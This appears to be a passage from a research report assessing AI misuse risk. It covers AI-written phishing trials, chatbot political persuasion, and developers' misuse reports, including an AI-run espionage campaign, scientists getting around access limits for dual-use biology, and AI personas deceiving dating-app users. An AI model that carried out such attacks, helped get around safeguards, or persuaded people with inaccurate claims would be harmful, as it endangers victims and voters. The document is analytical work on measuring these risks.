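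Czybik and colleagues list three earlier trials that were larger still, with between 9,129 and 36,699 recipients, but all of them used fixed templates instead of messages written for each person. In one, click rates exceeded 30%, particularly in smaller companies. Click rates vary so much between workplaces that a single rate is weak evidence of how often the public as a whole would click.

### Why a click is not a loss

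A phishing email costs someone money only if it arrives, the person opens it and clicks, they give away a password or money, and nobody recovers the loss. The experiments mostly measured whether people clicked.

| Stage | Heiding and colleagues | Heiding and Lermen | Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered | Not a test of normal filtering | Not reported | 89.5%, with the spam filter told to allow the emails |
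| Opened | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Clicked | 54% for AI | 11% of people | 10.0% for personalized AI |
| Gave credentials or money | Assumed | Not measured | Not measured |
| Loss not recovered | Not measured | One person's account of a real scam | Not measured |

Companies that test their own staff often measure only clicks too. *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing* (Townsend, 2026) describes an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks that recommends also measuring how many people give away their credentials and how many report the email.

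Heiding and colleagues estimated the missing stages in order to work out an attacker's profit:

*expected revenue per email = chance of a click × chance that a click leads to payment × average payment*

They used an average payment of $136, based on industry estimates. They found no credible figure for how often a click on a phishing email leads to payment, so they used conversion rates from legitimate marketing, where the median is 2.35% and industries range from 0.6% to 7.9%. At the median rate, an AI email earns an average of 0.538 × 0.0235 × $136, or about $1.72. The low and high rates give $0.44 and $5.78, so the estimate varies thirteenfold depending on the assumed conversion rate alone.

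Their conclusion that AI can make phishing up to 50 times as profitable depends on these assumptions. They also left out the time it takes to turn a click into money, and acknowledge that this probably makes their profit estimates too high. At one minute of human time per email, 1,000 AI emails would earn about $100 an hour after costs. If the criminal also had to spend ten minutes on each person who clicked, earnings would fall to about $16 an hour.

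### Better attacks and more attacks

AI can increase harm even if each message is less persuasive than a human expert's. In the university trial, the researcher took 11 hours and 40 minutes to produce 100 emails, which got 24 clicks. The AI needed about 45 seconds per email, so it could produce about 930 in the same time. At a 10% click rate, those would get about 93 clicks, nearly four times as many as the researcher's emails got. Computing and search would cost about $28.

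On click rate alone, the AI did less than half as well as the researcher. Whether AI makes attacks better also depends on what it replaces. A criminal who used to write each email by hand would get fewer clicks per email, while one who used to send everyone the same message would get more. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), an earlier study, estimated that an attacker using a language model would pay 34 cents for a personalized email and 25 cents for an ordinary one. The difference is so small that an attacker would have little reason to keep sending ordinary emails.

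Sending more phishing messages eventually adds fewer victims per message. Once a criminal has emailed everyone at a university, further emails go to people who have already ignored one, and some of them will have reported it.

### What could limit the losses

Filters can stop messages before anyone sees them, but the evidence on how well they work is mixed. When Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge 363 phishing emails, it flagged 97.25% of them. If a filter caught the same share in practice, an attacker paying five cents per email would spend about $1.82 for each one that got through, slightly more than the $1.72 that email would earn.

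Claude also raised no false alarms, but the test included only 18 legitimate emails. Its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 15%, which would make a filter unusable. The university's commercial filter did far worse at catching phishing, flagging only one of the 3,949 emails that Czybik and colleagues tested it on. They note that filters become more useful once a campaign shows a pattern, such as repeated sender names. But Heiding and Lermen point out that attackers can use the same AI models as defenders and revise a message until it passes the filter.

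Banks can still stop a loss after the victim has been fooled. In 2025, an FBI team worked with banks to freeze $679 million of $1.16 billion in attempted thefts, or 58%. That rate isn't typical, since the team handled only 3,900 incidents in a year when IC3 received more than a million complaints, and transfers are easier to freeze when they are reported quickly. Cryptocurrency payments are generally harder to reverse, and complaints involving cryptocurrency accounted for $11.4 billion of the year's losses.

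Criminals also need people to collect the money. Victims lost $7.2 billion to fake cryptocurrency investments, the costliest scams in the FBI's report. The scammers build trust over a long period before asking for large sums. The groups that run these scams are mostly in Southeast Asia and use trafficked people as forced labour.

Suppose a fraud group has enough workers to handle 200 replies a month and currently gets 100. If AI lets it send ten times as many messages, it might get 1,000 replies, but it could still handle only 200. The number of victims would roughly double instead of rising tenfold, or rise slightly more if the group could pick out the most promising replies. A study of first emails would not measure the effect of this limit.

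AI may also be reducing how much labour limits scam groups. The FBI reports that investment scammers use AI to generate thousands of different conversations quickly, and Reuters found that workers in scam compounds have to use language models on their targets. If models can generate most of the conversation, labour will limit these groups much less. Measuring that would require experiments on long conversations, which the phishing trials did not include.

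### What the official figures count

The FBI's figures cover actual losses but are a poor measure of AI's effect. The phishing category, which also includes spoofing (faking a sender's identity), shows fewer complaints and much larger losses.

| Phishing and spoofing | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 298,878 | 193,407 | 191,561 |
| Reported losses | $18.7 million | $70.0 million | $215.8 million |
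| Average per complaint | $63 | $362 | $1,127 |

Better scams could produce this pattern, but so could changes in who reports or in how complaints are classified. Most people delete phishing messages without reporting them, so the number of complaints doesn't measure how many were sent. When phishing leads to a larger crime, the loss may appear in another category, such as business email compromise. These scams, which trick companies into sending payments, cost $3.0 billion in 2025.

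SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) notes that the 2025 report is the first with a section on AI. IC3 records the type of crime for each complaint and also labels the complaint AI-related if it contains information about AI. It applied the label to 22,364 complaints (2.2% of all complaints), with losses of $893 million (4.3% of all losses). Investment scams account for $632 million of these losses, and phishing and spoofing for only $10 million.

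SecureWorld calls the $893 million a floor. That is reasonable as a description of how much fraud involves AI, because victims often can't tell whether a person or a model wrote to them, and the FBI says many don't realize how far AI may be involved. Some don't file complaints because they don't know they are victims. When the FBI contacted 3,780 people caught up in cryptocurrency investment scams in 2025, 78% were unaware of the fraud.

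The harm that AI has added could be well above or well below $893 million. It could be lower because some of the scams labelled as involving AI would have worked without it, and some victims may be wrong about its role.

The overall trend doesn't show whether AI has increased losses from fraud either. Losses reported to IC3 grew by about 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, mostly before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. They grew by 21%, 33% and 26% in the next three years. Reported losses grew faster before criminals had good chatbots, but without AI the growth might have slowed even more.

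## Political persuasion by chatbots

Fraud is persuasion for money. Political persuasion is for votes and is usually legal, so a chatbot that changes people's minds isn't necessarily doing harm. It becomes misuse when, for example, a foreign government runs a covert campaign or a group knowingly spreads false claims. Six things have to happen before a chatbot changes an election result:

1. A voter comes across the chatbot.
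2. The voter talks to it for long enough to hear its case.
3. The voter's attitude changes.
4. The change lasts until election day.
5. The voter votes differently, or votes instead of staying at home.
6. Enough voters do this to change the result.

In most experiments, researchers pay people to talk to a chatbot, which guarantees the first two stages. These experiments measure the third stage well, and a few follow people long enough to test the fourth. For the fifth, researchers can only ask people how they would vote.

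### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, final agreement was 9.4 points higher than in a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

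The experiments also compared ways of making the models more persuasive.

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of about the same size | 3.5 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.9 |
| A reward model that picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of a basic instruction to persuade | 2.3 |
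| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

The reward model predicts which of at least 12 possible replies will change the person's mind most, and the chatbot sends that one. This method raised the persuasive effect of a small, publicly downloadable model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as the older GPT-4o. Safeguards on the best commercial models would therefore not stop a determined group from building a persuasive chatbot.

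The small gain from personal information is surprising, because much of the worry about AI persuasion concerns messages tailored to each voter. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one. It found no clear advantage for interactive messages either, which conflicts with the 2.9-point gain in the table. A difference of that size is easier to detect in the larger experiments.

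Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and each additional claim was associated with a rise of about 0.3 points in persuasion. But models were also less accurate when they did this. In fact-checking, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were rated accurate when it was instructed to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods would shift agreement by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

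The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, a model that produces many claims quickly gets more of them wrong. Participants in a later set of experiments could hardly tell, since the share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied.

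Those later experiments compared AI with skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI models shifted attitudes by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. The debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. When participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to charity, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while canvassers from a fundraising firm raised it by 7 pence.

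Much of the AI models' advantage over human debaters came from speed and length. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited an AI model to a human pace and length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. This suggests that the advantage would be smaller in text messages, where a 300-word reply would look odd.

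### From points on a scale to votes

A shift of 9.4 points is an average change in ratings, not the percentage of people who changed sides. Suppose 100 voters rate two candidates on a single scale from 0 to 100 and vote for the candidate on their side of 50. If everyone moves up three points, the average rises by three points, but only those who started less than three points below 50 change their vote. The average also rises by three points if three people move from 0 to 100 and nobody else moves, and in that case three votes change.

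Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, therefore also asked about voting. In three of their four experiments, people discussed a real national election with a chatbot that argued for one of the two main candidates. In the American experiment, for example, participants named the policy or personal quality that mattered most to them and then discussed it with the chatbot over three rounds. The preference shifts in the next table come from an online summary of the paper, and the other figures come from the study's supplement.

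| Election | Participants | Shift in preference (0–100 scale) | Difference in stated vote (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
| Canadian federal, 2025 | 1,530 | About 10 | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Polish presidential, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |

The last column compares people who talked to a candidate's chatbot with people who talked to the rival's, so it combines the effects of two opposing chatbots. A campaign whose rival had no chatbot would gain less than the column shows. In the American experiment, the share of people intending to vote for Harris rose by 2.1 points after a conversation with the pro-Harris chatbot, and the share for Trump rose by 1.4 points after one with the pro-Trump chatbot.

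In the fourth experiment, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, the chatbot moved strong opponents by nearly 15 points, although only about 100 of them took part. One explanation for the pattern is that people are harder to persuade when they already know a lot about the choice. If so, chatbots would matter more in ballot measures and little-known local races than in a presidential election.

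It's unclear how much participants knew about the chatbot's purpose. Nature Asia (2025) describes them as aware that the AI would try to persuade them. According to the supplement, however, the researchers told the American participants beforehand that the AI was neutral and explained its instructions afterwards. The American results may therefore apply more to an assistant that people trust than to an openly partisan campaign bot.

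### How much lasts until election day

About a third of the persuasive effect seems to last a month. In the 2025 British experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Lin and colleagues estimate that 34% of the shift in Americans' candidate preferences, or about one point on the scale, remained more than a month later.

The American estimate is less certain than it looks. It comes from comparing how much each person had changed at the two times, but a direct comparison of the two groups gives 26%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. At the follow-up, people who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were still 3 points more likely to say they would vote for Harris, but the pro-Trump chatbot no longer had any measurable effect on support for Trump.

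Most of the effect disappears over longer periods. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 at a follow-up five to ten months later, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to detect. A campaign would therefore gain most from conversations in the last few weeks before an election, unless it could get people to keep coming back.

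### The cost of a persuaded voter

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) separate receiving a message from accepting it. They first measured acceptance in two survey experiments with about 10,000 people. In one, a chatbot and a three-minute video both argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower in-state tuition at state colleges. Each immediately raised support by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained five weeks later. The chatbot's effect was the same whether it presented itself as an AI or a person. In the other experiment, which covered three issues, a chatbot was no more persuasive than real 30- to 60-second campaign ads.

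Since acceptance was about equal, the comparison depends on what it costs to get people to watch an ad or talk to a chatbot:

*cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ chance that this changes the person's position*

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ads that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 1% of 5 points, or 0.05 points | $100 |
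| Chatbot, advertised on Meta | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta with a $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, with participants from a paid survey site | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

The chatbot's costs come from real attempts to recruit people. For example, the researchers spent $199.74 on the first set of Meta ads and got 55 conversations, at $3.63 each. Computing added five cents per conversation, bringing the total to $3.68. Dividing $3.68 by 0.05 gives about $74.

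The chatbot looks cheaper mainly because of how the calculation adjusts survey results to real-world conditions. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of an ad's effect in a survey would survive on YouTube, where people pay less attention. The median answer was 14%, but the calculation uses the lowest, 1%, and assumes that the chatbot keeps 100% of its effect. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both assumptions, and add that people from the survey site seemed more persuadable or more willing to engage than those from Meta.

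If the ads kept 14% of their survey effect, they would cost about $7 per persuaded voter instead of $100. They would be cheaper than every chatbot option if they kept more than about 2%. If ads and chatbots lost the same share of their effects, chatbots would cost 48 to 74 times as much per persuaded voter. The published figures are therefore better evidence of what it costs to start a conversation than of whether chatbots persuade voters cheaply. A "persuaded voter" here is someone who changed their position on a policy, which may not change how they vote.

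Chen and colleagues conclude that ads are easier to scale up. The survey site has only about 110,000 American users, enough for 5,500 persuaded voters. They estimate that showing the paid Meta ad to 130 million adults would persuade about 57,000, more than the 21,000 they expect from a month of YouTube ads. But the YouTube figure also uses the 1% assumption, and it would be 294,000 at 14%.

### What ordinary campaigns achieve

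Field experiments provide a base rate for the effect of real campaigning. In these studies, a campaign contacts randomly selected voters, and researchers compare them with voters it left alone. Kalla and Broockman's *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017) combines 40 such experiments and estimates that campaign contact and advertising have an average effect of zero on which candidate people choose in a general election. Kalla and Broockman also ran nine new experiments, which increased the evidence on personal contact tenfold and also showed an average effect of zero.

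Persuasion can work even though its average effect is zero. PoliSciData's summary of the paper lists two exceptions. One is when a candidate holds unusually unpopular positions and the opposing side invests heavily in finding persuadable voters. The other is when a campaign contacts people long before election day and researchers measure the effect immediately, but this effect tends to fade.

The first exception may matter more for AI. *What campaigns need to know about the difficulty of persuading* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) describes how the canvassing group Working America used early experiments to find out which voters it could persuade. In one state, this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polling, experience and intuition. A chatbot that can hold thousands of conversations would make such experiments much cheaper. AI could therefore make campaigns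 more effective by identifying persuadable voters, even if it were no more persuasive than a canvasser.

Pack questions the finding of zero effect in *Does political campaigning make a difference to election results?*, citing British research that compared parties' activity and spending across constituencies and found that local campaigning had an effect. These comparisons are weaker evidence than randomized experiments, because parties may campaign hardest where they were already likely to gain votes. Pack himself treats the American result as a warning that less careful analyses can easily mislead.

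Survey experiments and field experiments can produce very different results for the same activity. In the 2026 experiments, professional canvassers shifted people's policy attitudes by 6.9 points, yet personal contact by real campaigns has had no average effect on candidate choice. This is partly because opinions on a policy are easier to change than a vote for a party. Earlier field experiments found that long conversations with canvassers can change political attitudes durably. But a chatbot's effect could shrink just as much between a survey and a real election, even if its effect in the survey is twice as large as a canvasser's.

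### AI in the 2026 campaigns

Campaigns have started trying chatbot persuasion with real voters. Before Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court election, the group Defend Our Courts sent AI-powered text messages supporting Chris Taylor to voters it had identified as undecided. Wisconsin Public Radio reports that more than 1.1 million people received the texts and over 10,000 (about 0.9%) replied. Chen and colleagues found almost the same rate on Meta, where 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the paid ad sent the chatbot at least two messages.

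This low rate limits how many votes the conversations could have won. If talking to the chatbot raised the chance of voting for Taylor by 2 to 10 percentage points, roughly the range in Lin and colleagues' experiments, 10,000 conversations would produce 200 to 1,000 votes. Some of the people who replied were probably supporters already or wanted the messages to stop, so the true number could be lower. Taylor won by a large margin, according to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*, so the conversations almost certainly didn't decide the race, though they could decide a very close one.

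The texts may have had more effect on the people who never replied. Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly study finds* describes research in which ordinary text messages raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points in the 2018 midterms. The same effect on 1.1 million people would bring out 2,750 extra voters, though not all would vote for the sender's candidate. Lin and colleagues' chatbots also made American supporters of a candidate 2 to 3 points more likely to say they would vote, but people often say they will vote and then don't.

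More campaigns used AI texting in the November midterms. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes chatbots that can hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, used AI texting even though he describes himself as personally against AI. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), some people in the political texting industry expect AI to be revolutionary, while others think texts are a limited and annoying tool that AI won't improve.

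These reports show that campaigns are using chatbots, but not that the chatbots are winning votes. Replies to a chatbot are a poor measure of votes won, much as clicks are a poor measure of losses from phishing. A campaign could learn more by randomly assigning voters to get AI conversations, ordinary texts or nothing, and then surveying all three groups. Official records would show who voted, but researchers would have to rely on voters to say which candidate they chose.

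### Assistants people already use

All these estimates assume that a campaign has to find voters and get them to talk. But people who already use an assistant such as ChatGPT start the conversation themselves. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reports that some voters used AI to research their midterm ballots and to decide whom to vote for. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that millions of Americans are turning to AI for election information, and that chatbots got facts about voting wrong and recommended candidates.

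These users have already passed the first two stages, at no cost to anyone who wants to influence them. Many probably ask shortly before they vote, which leaves little time for the effect to fade. Suppose 10 million voters ask an assistant about their ballot, and its answers make them one percentage point more likely to choose one party's candidates. That would give the party 100,000 more votes, a hundred times the upper estimate for the Wisconsin conversations, even though the effect on each person is smaller.

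For this to happen, the answers would have to favor the same side across many conversations. Random mistakes would mostly cancel out between candidates, although a wrong date or polling place could still keep someone from voting. Unintended bias would not be misuse in the usual sense, but a company could also bias its model deliberately. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that developers could influence political contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Developers could do this without reaching new voters or showing anyone an advertisement.

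Most experiments also test only one or two conversations, while a regular user may have hundreds. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as people come to trust them. But someone who wants to know when the polls close may ignore an argument about tax policy. Researchers can check an assistant's answers for a political lean by asking it the same questions many times, but this wouldn't show whether the lean changes votes. To find that out, they would need to randomly assign consenting regular users to different versions of an assistant for several months before an election.

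## What developers' misuse reports show about actual use

Much of the evidence of observed use comes from the companies that run the models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all publish reports on accounts they have banned and attacks they have investigated. The people in these reports had real targets, and some got past real defences. No trial described so far has tested people against real defences. But each report covers only what the company noticed and chose to publish.

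### The espionage campaign of 2025

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. It banned the accounts it found and notified affected organizations.

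Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the move from studying a network to attacking it, and decided what to steal. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

Claude's mistakes also hindered the attackers. It often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have passwords that did not work, and presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

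Outsiders have good reason to be cautious about the 80–90% figure. Anthropic inferred it from the pace and volume of requests but did not publish the calculation. In its two worked examples, people account for only about 3–5% of the working time, so the figure must measure something other than time. Anthropic also did not name the victims or publish the technical traces that would let other security teams look for the same group, though it did publish such traces for several hacking cases in 2026.

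Even an accurate figure would not measure uplift. If people used to do all the work and now do 10–20% of it, the same staff could in principle attack five to ten times as many targets. That assumes labour was the limit, Claude's work was as good as theirs, and checking it took no extra time. The group relied mostly on standard, freely available tools, so it could probably have run a smaller campaign without Claude, but nobody knows how many of the 30 organizations it would have broken into.

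### Five cases in biology

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) includes five cases of scientists whose use of Claude could have supported the development of biological weapons. Anthropic believes no company had published such evidence before. It withheld the names of the countries and institutions, and says it is not claiming that the scientists intended harm.

| Case | The scientists' work | Claude's help | What the safeguards did |
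|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Research to enhance a virus, planned at a military institute | Editing of later research documents | Blocked requests for help with a grant application, but not the later editing |
| 2 | Early plans for experiments on a virus with pandemic potential | Study planning, data analysis and editing over several weeks | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| 3 | Research on how a family of viruses evades the immune system | A complete grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
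| 4 | A catalogue of natural toxins and a tool for designing related molecules, with a medical goal | Development of both | Mostly did not block it |
| 5 | Redesign of toxins on a computer for a national research programme | Research and progress reports | Mostly did not block it |

The safeguards were not designed to block most of the work in the last two cases. Anthropic built its biology filter to keep novices from getting help with known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, whereas these users were trained scientists studying new compounds that could become medicines or poisons. In the third case, the scientist proposed to weaken a virus, which is a common step towards a vaccine. The same knowledge could help someone preserve or increase the virus's strength instead.

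In all five cases, people got around Anthropic's limits on where it offers its service. This is weak evidence that they meant to cause harm, because a cancer researcher in the same country would have to do the same to use Claude. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, and most were ordinary civilian science.

The content of the conversations doesn't establish intent either. Anthropic argues that a user who openly states a harmful aim is probably not very sophisticated, and that more capable users will make their work look beneficial. That is plausible, but it means an investigator would expect the same conversation about vaccines from an honest scientist and a careful weapons developer. The scientist may not know the purpose of the work. Most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet weapons programme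 Biopreparat believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

Anthropic takes the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers with dual-use projects, which have both beneficial and harmful uses, routinely get around its controls. It says they are not evidence that a biological threat assisted by Claude is imminent. Its report contains no evidence that anyone in the five cases decided to make a weapon, produced one or used one. But a state could have completed those stages without using Claude, so the cases can't show that harm is far off either.

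They also reveal little about how much difference Claude made. Anthropic judged Claude's help in the second case to be limited and mainly clerical, but gave no such estimate for the grant application in the third. Writing an application quickly is different from getting an experiment to work. Some users in the first case could use other companies' models when Claude refused, and the operator of the service they used regained access within days of a ban.

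The cases are still useful for choosing a threat model. Most of the laboratory evidence on uplift concerns novices, but the users Anthropic describes had training, colleagues and in some cases access to high-security laboratories. They are closer to the well-resourced teams in Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, and to the state programmes that Hersman and Nelson say AI companies neglect. However, Anthropic went looking for activity linked to state institutions, so its results can't show whether such teams are a bigger threat than lone attackers.

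### New abilities or faster work

OpenAI's reports mostly describe people adding AI to things they already did. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) cites a hacking group and a scam network that tried to make their existing work more efficient and less prone to error. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) again found people combining AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts.

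In OpenAI's recent political influence cases, AI also made parts of the campaigns easier, but the operators still had to find an audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an elaborate operation that was built around a fake think tank and seems to have reached relatively small audiences. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed another Russian campaign, in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of the material from that campaign's fake research centre appeared to be original work by local employees, who seemed not to know whom they were working for.

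Google has reported a larger change, though its descriptions have varied. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers had moved beyond productivity gains to malware that uses AI to change its behaviour while running. Three months later, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) again emphasized productivity gains. The May edition described use on an "industrial scale". That month, Google also reported the first case in which it believes an attacker used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google thinks finding it first may have prevented this.

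*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system, covered in Google's November 2026 report, that attacks computers whose owners have not yet installed a new security fix. Google believes this was the first attack to run entirely without a person involved, whereas people had to approve the main steps of the 2025 espionage campaign. Investigators found victims' data on the hackers' server, so some of the attacks evidently worked. However, Google did not disclose how many attacks succeeded, and some exploits written by AI failed, according to *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026).

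Even so, Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, told reporters that attackers mostly still go after known problems that nobody has fixed, but much faster and on a larger scale. The reports from both companies therefore contain more evidence of faster work than of new kinds of attack. A group that can attack ten times as many targets may still do more damage than one that learns a new technique.

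Whether an ability is new also depends on who has it. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) describes Google's concern that AI helps weaker attackers do what only states could do before. In a possible example from Anthropic's September report, one French-speaking activist used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw, broke into at least four websites with it, and separately took about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform. A skilled team could have done this years ago. The activist may not have been able to do it without AI, but Anthropic doesn't report the activist's prior skills.

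The same report also has evidence on how the need for human labour limits fraud. A studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps on which users paid to exchange messages with what they thought were real people. During two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 characters run by Claude sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, an average of at most 94 per person. The studio still hired people for video calls, and it had about one real profile for every three artificial ones. AI models can evidently handle most of a long deceptive conversation. Anthropic does not say how much money the users lost.

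### What never reaches a report

A developer sees only what people do on its own service. Anthropic acknowledges this limit when discussing the espionage campaign, and OpenAI has found that the people it investigates often use several platforms and sometimes several models. A company may therefore see only a harmless-looking part of a harmful project, or credit its own model with work done by another. Google has a wider view because its security staff also investigate break-ins at other organizations, but they see only the cases that reach them.

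People can download open-weight models and run them on their own computers, which leaves the developer with no record of how they are used. The automated system that Google found in November used some open-weight models, and the investigation depended on a server the hackers had left exposed. More careful hackers might have left nothing to find. If stronger safeguards drive people from commercial services to downloaded models, the number of reported cases could fall while misuse stays the same or grows.

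Companies also miss some misuse on their own services. They are more likely to notice a user who asks for obviously dangerous things, sends an unusual number of requests or reuses an account already linked to a known group. Anthropic reports that only one of its misuse cases, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. This may be because the safeguards on those models work, because fewer suspicious people have access to them, or because the ones who do are better at hiding.

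Finally, a company decides which cases to publish. Anthropic says its September cases are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical misuse. It also has a commercial interest in how readers interpret them. Anthropic ends the biology section by recommending filters combined with special access for trusted users, which is how it already sells its strongest biology models. Dramatic cases support that policy, although too many would make the company look careless. These incentives are a reason not to treat the cases as a representative sample, though they don't make the cases false.

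An invented example shows how little the number of published cases reveals about the number of attempts. Suppose 1,000 groups try to misuse AI in a year, 40% of them use one company's models, the company detects 10% of those, and it publishes a quarter of what it detects. It would publish ten cases:

*1,000 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 10*

If a company published 10 misuse cases one year and 20 the next, the number of groups misusing its models could have doubled. Equally, the company could have become twice as good at detecting them, or published half of its cases instead of a quarter. The published cases are a minimum for the number of attempts. They are probably also more serious than average, so multiplying their typical damage by an estimate of all attempts would overstate the total damage.

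A misuse report can show that someone made an attempt, and sometimes that it succeeded. Anthropic found that a group in Yemen had used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket and had test-fired the rocket. The test seems to have failed, since the group returned within hours to ask Claude why. This is good evidence of intent and of a technical failure, but it doesn't show how many other groups are doing the same or how far this one would have got with human programmers.

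To show whether misuse is becoming more common, a developer could repeat a search like Anthropic's 30-day one at regular intervals, using the same definition each time and publishing how much activity it searched. Figures that don't depend on any developer's records would also help. According to Otto, Google counted 22 previously unknown flaws under attack in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. That count includes flaws attacked with the help of downloaded models, but also flaws attacked without any AI.

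Finding out what would have happened without the model is harder. In its September report, Anthropic defines uplift as the additional harm due to AI and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of attacks. It reports, for example, that one group went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours, but not how long the same group took before it used AI. Investigators who followed a group from before it adopted AI could make that comparison. They could also watch what happens after a ban, since a long drop in a group's attacks would suggest that it had depended on the model. If the attacks continued, the group might not have needed AI, or it might have switched to another company's model.

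## When test results overstate risk and when they understate it

In each of the nine cases, researchers or companies measured some of the stages between a model's ability and actual harm, and assumed or left out the rest. The table shows how each result could mislead someone who reads it as an estimate of harm from AI.

| Case | What they measured | Assumed or left out | Likely direction of error | Later evidence |
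|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past biological attacks | Recorded attempts and casualties | Unnoticed attempts, and any change in what keeps attacks rare | Understates, if AI makes attacks easier | Anthropic found trained scientists doing worrying research with Claude |
| Written attack plans | Experts' scores | Laboratory work, materials, defences | Overstates practical ability, though refusals lowered some scores | Scores rose in 2026, but plans still had serious gaps |
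| Laboratory trial with 153 novices | Tasks completed | Getting materials, joining the tasks together, secrecy | Overstates success at a whole project, understates help from newer models | Many failures came from wrong advice that newer models no longer give |
| Righetti's estimate of deaths | Little directly | How many more people would try | Unclear, and possibly large | Mid-2025 models probably fell short of his laboratory condition |
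| Cyber risk models | Benchmark scores and expert opinion | Defenders' response, limits on access | Overstates by ignoring defenders, understates because the scores are old | AI became much better at hacking |
| Claude Mythos | Flaws found, simulated networks taken over | Active defenders, victims' losses | Overstates success against well-defended networks | Recorded flaws doubled, while the exploited share stayed near 1.4% |
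| AI phishing | Clicks | Filters, payments, recovered money | Overstates losses per email, understates the number of emails | In a larger trial, AI got under half an expert's click rate |
| Political chatbots | Attitudes after a conversation | Finding voters, actual votes | Overstates | About 0.9% of voters replied to AI texts in Wisconsin |
| Misuse reports | Cases that companies noticed and published | Undetected use, and what people could do without AI | Understates the number of attempts, overstates their typical severity | Google counted more previously unknown flaws under attack, with or without AI |

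### Why tests overstate risk

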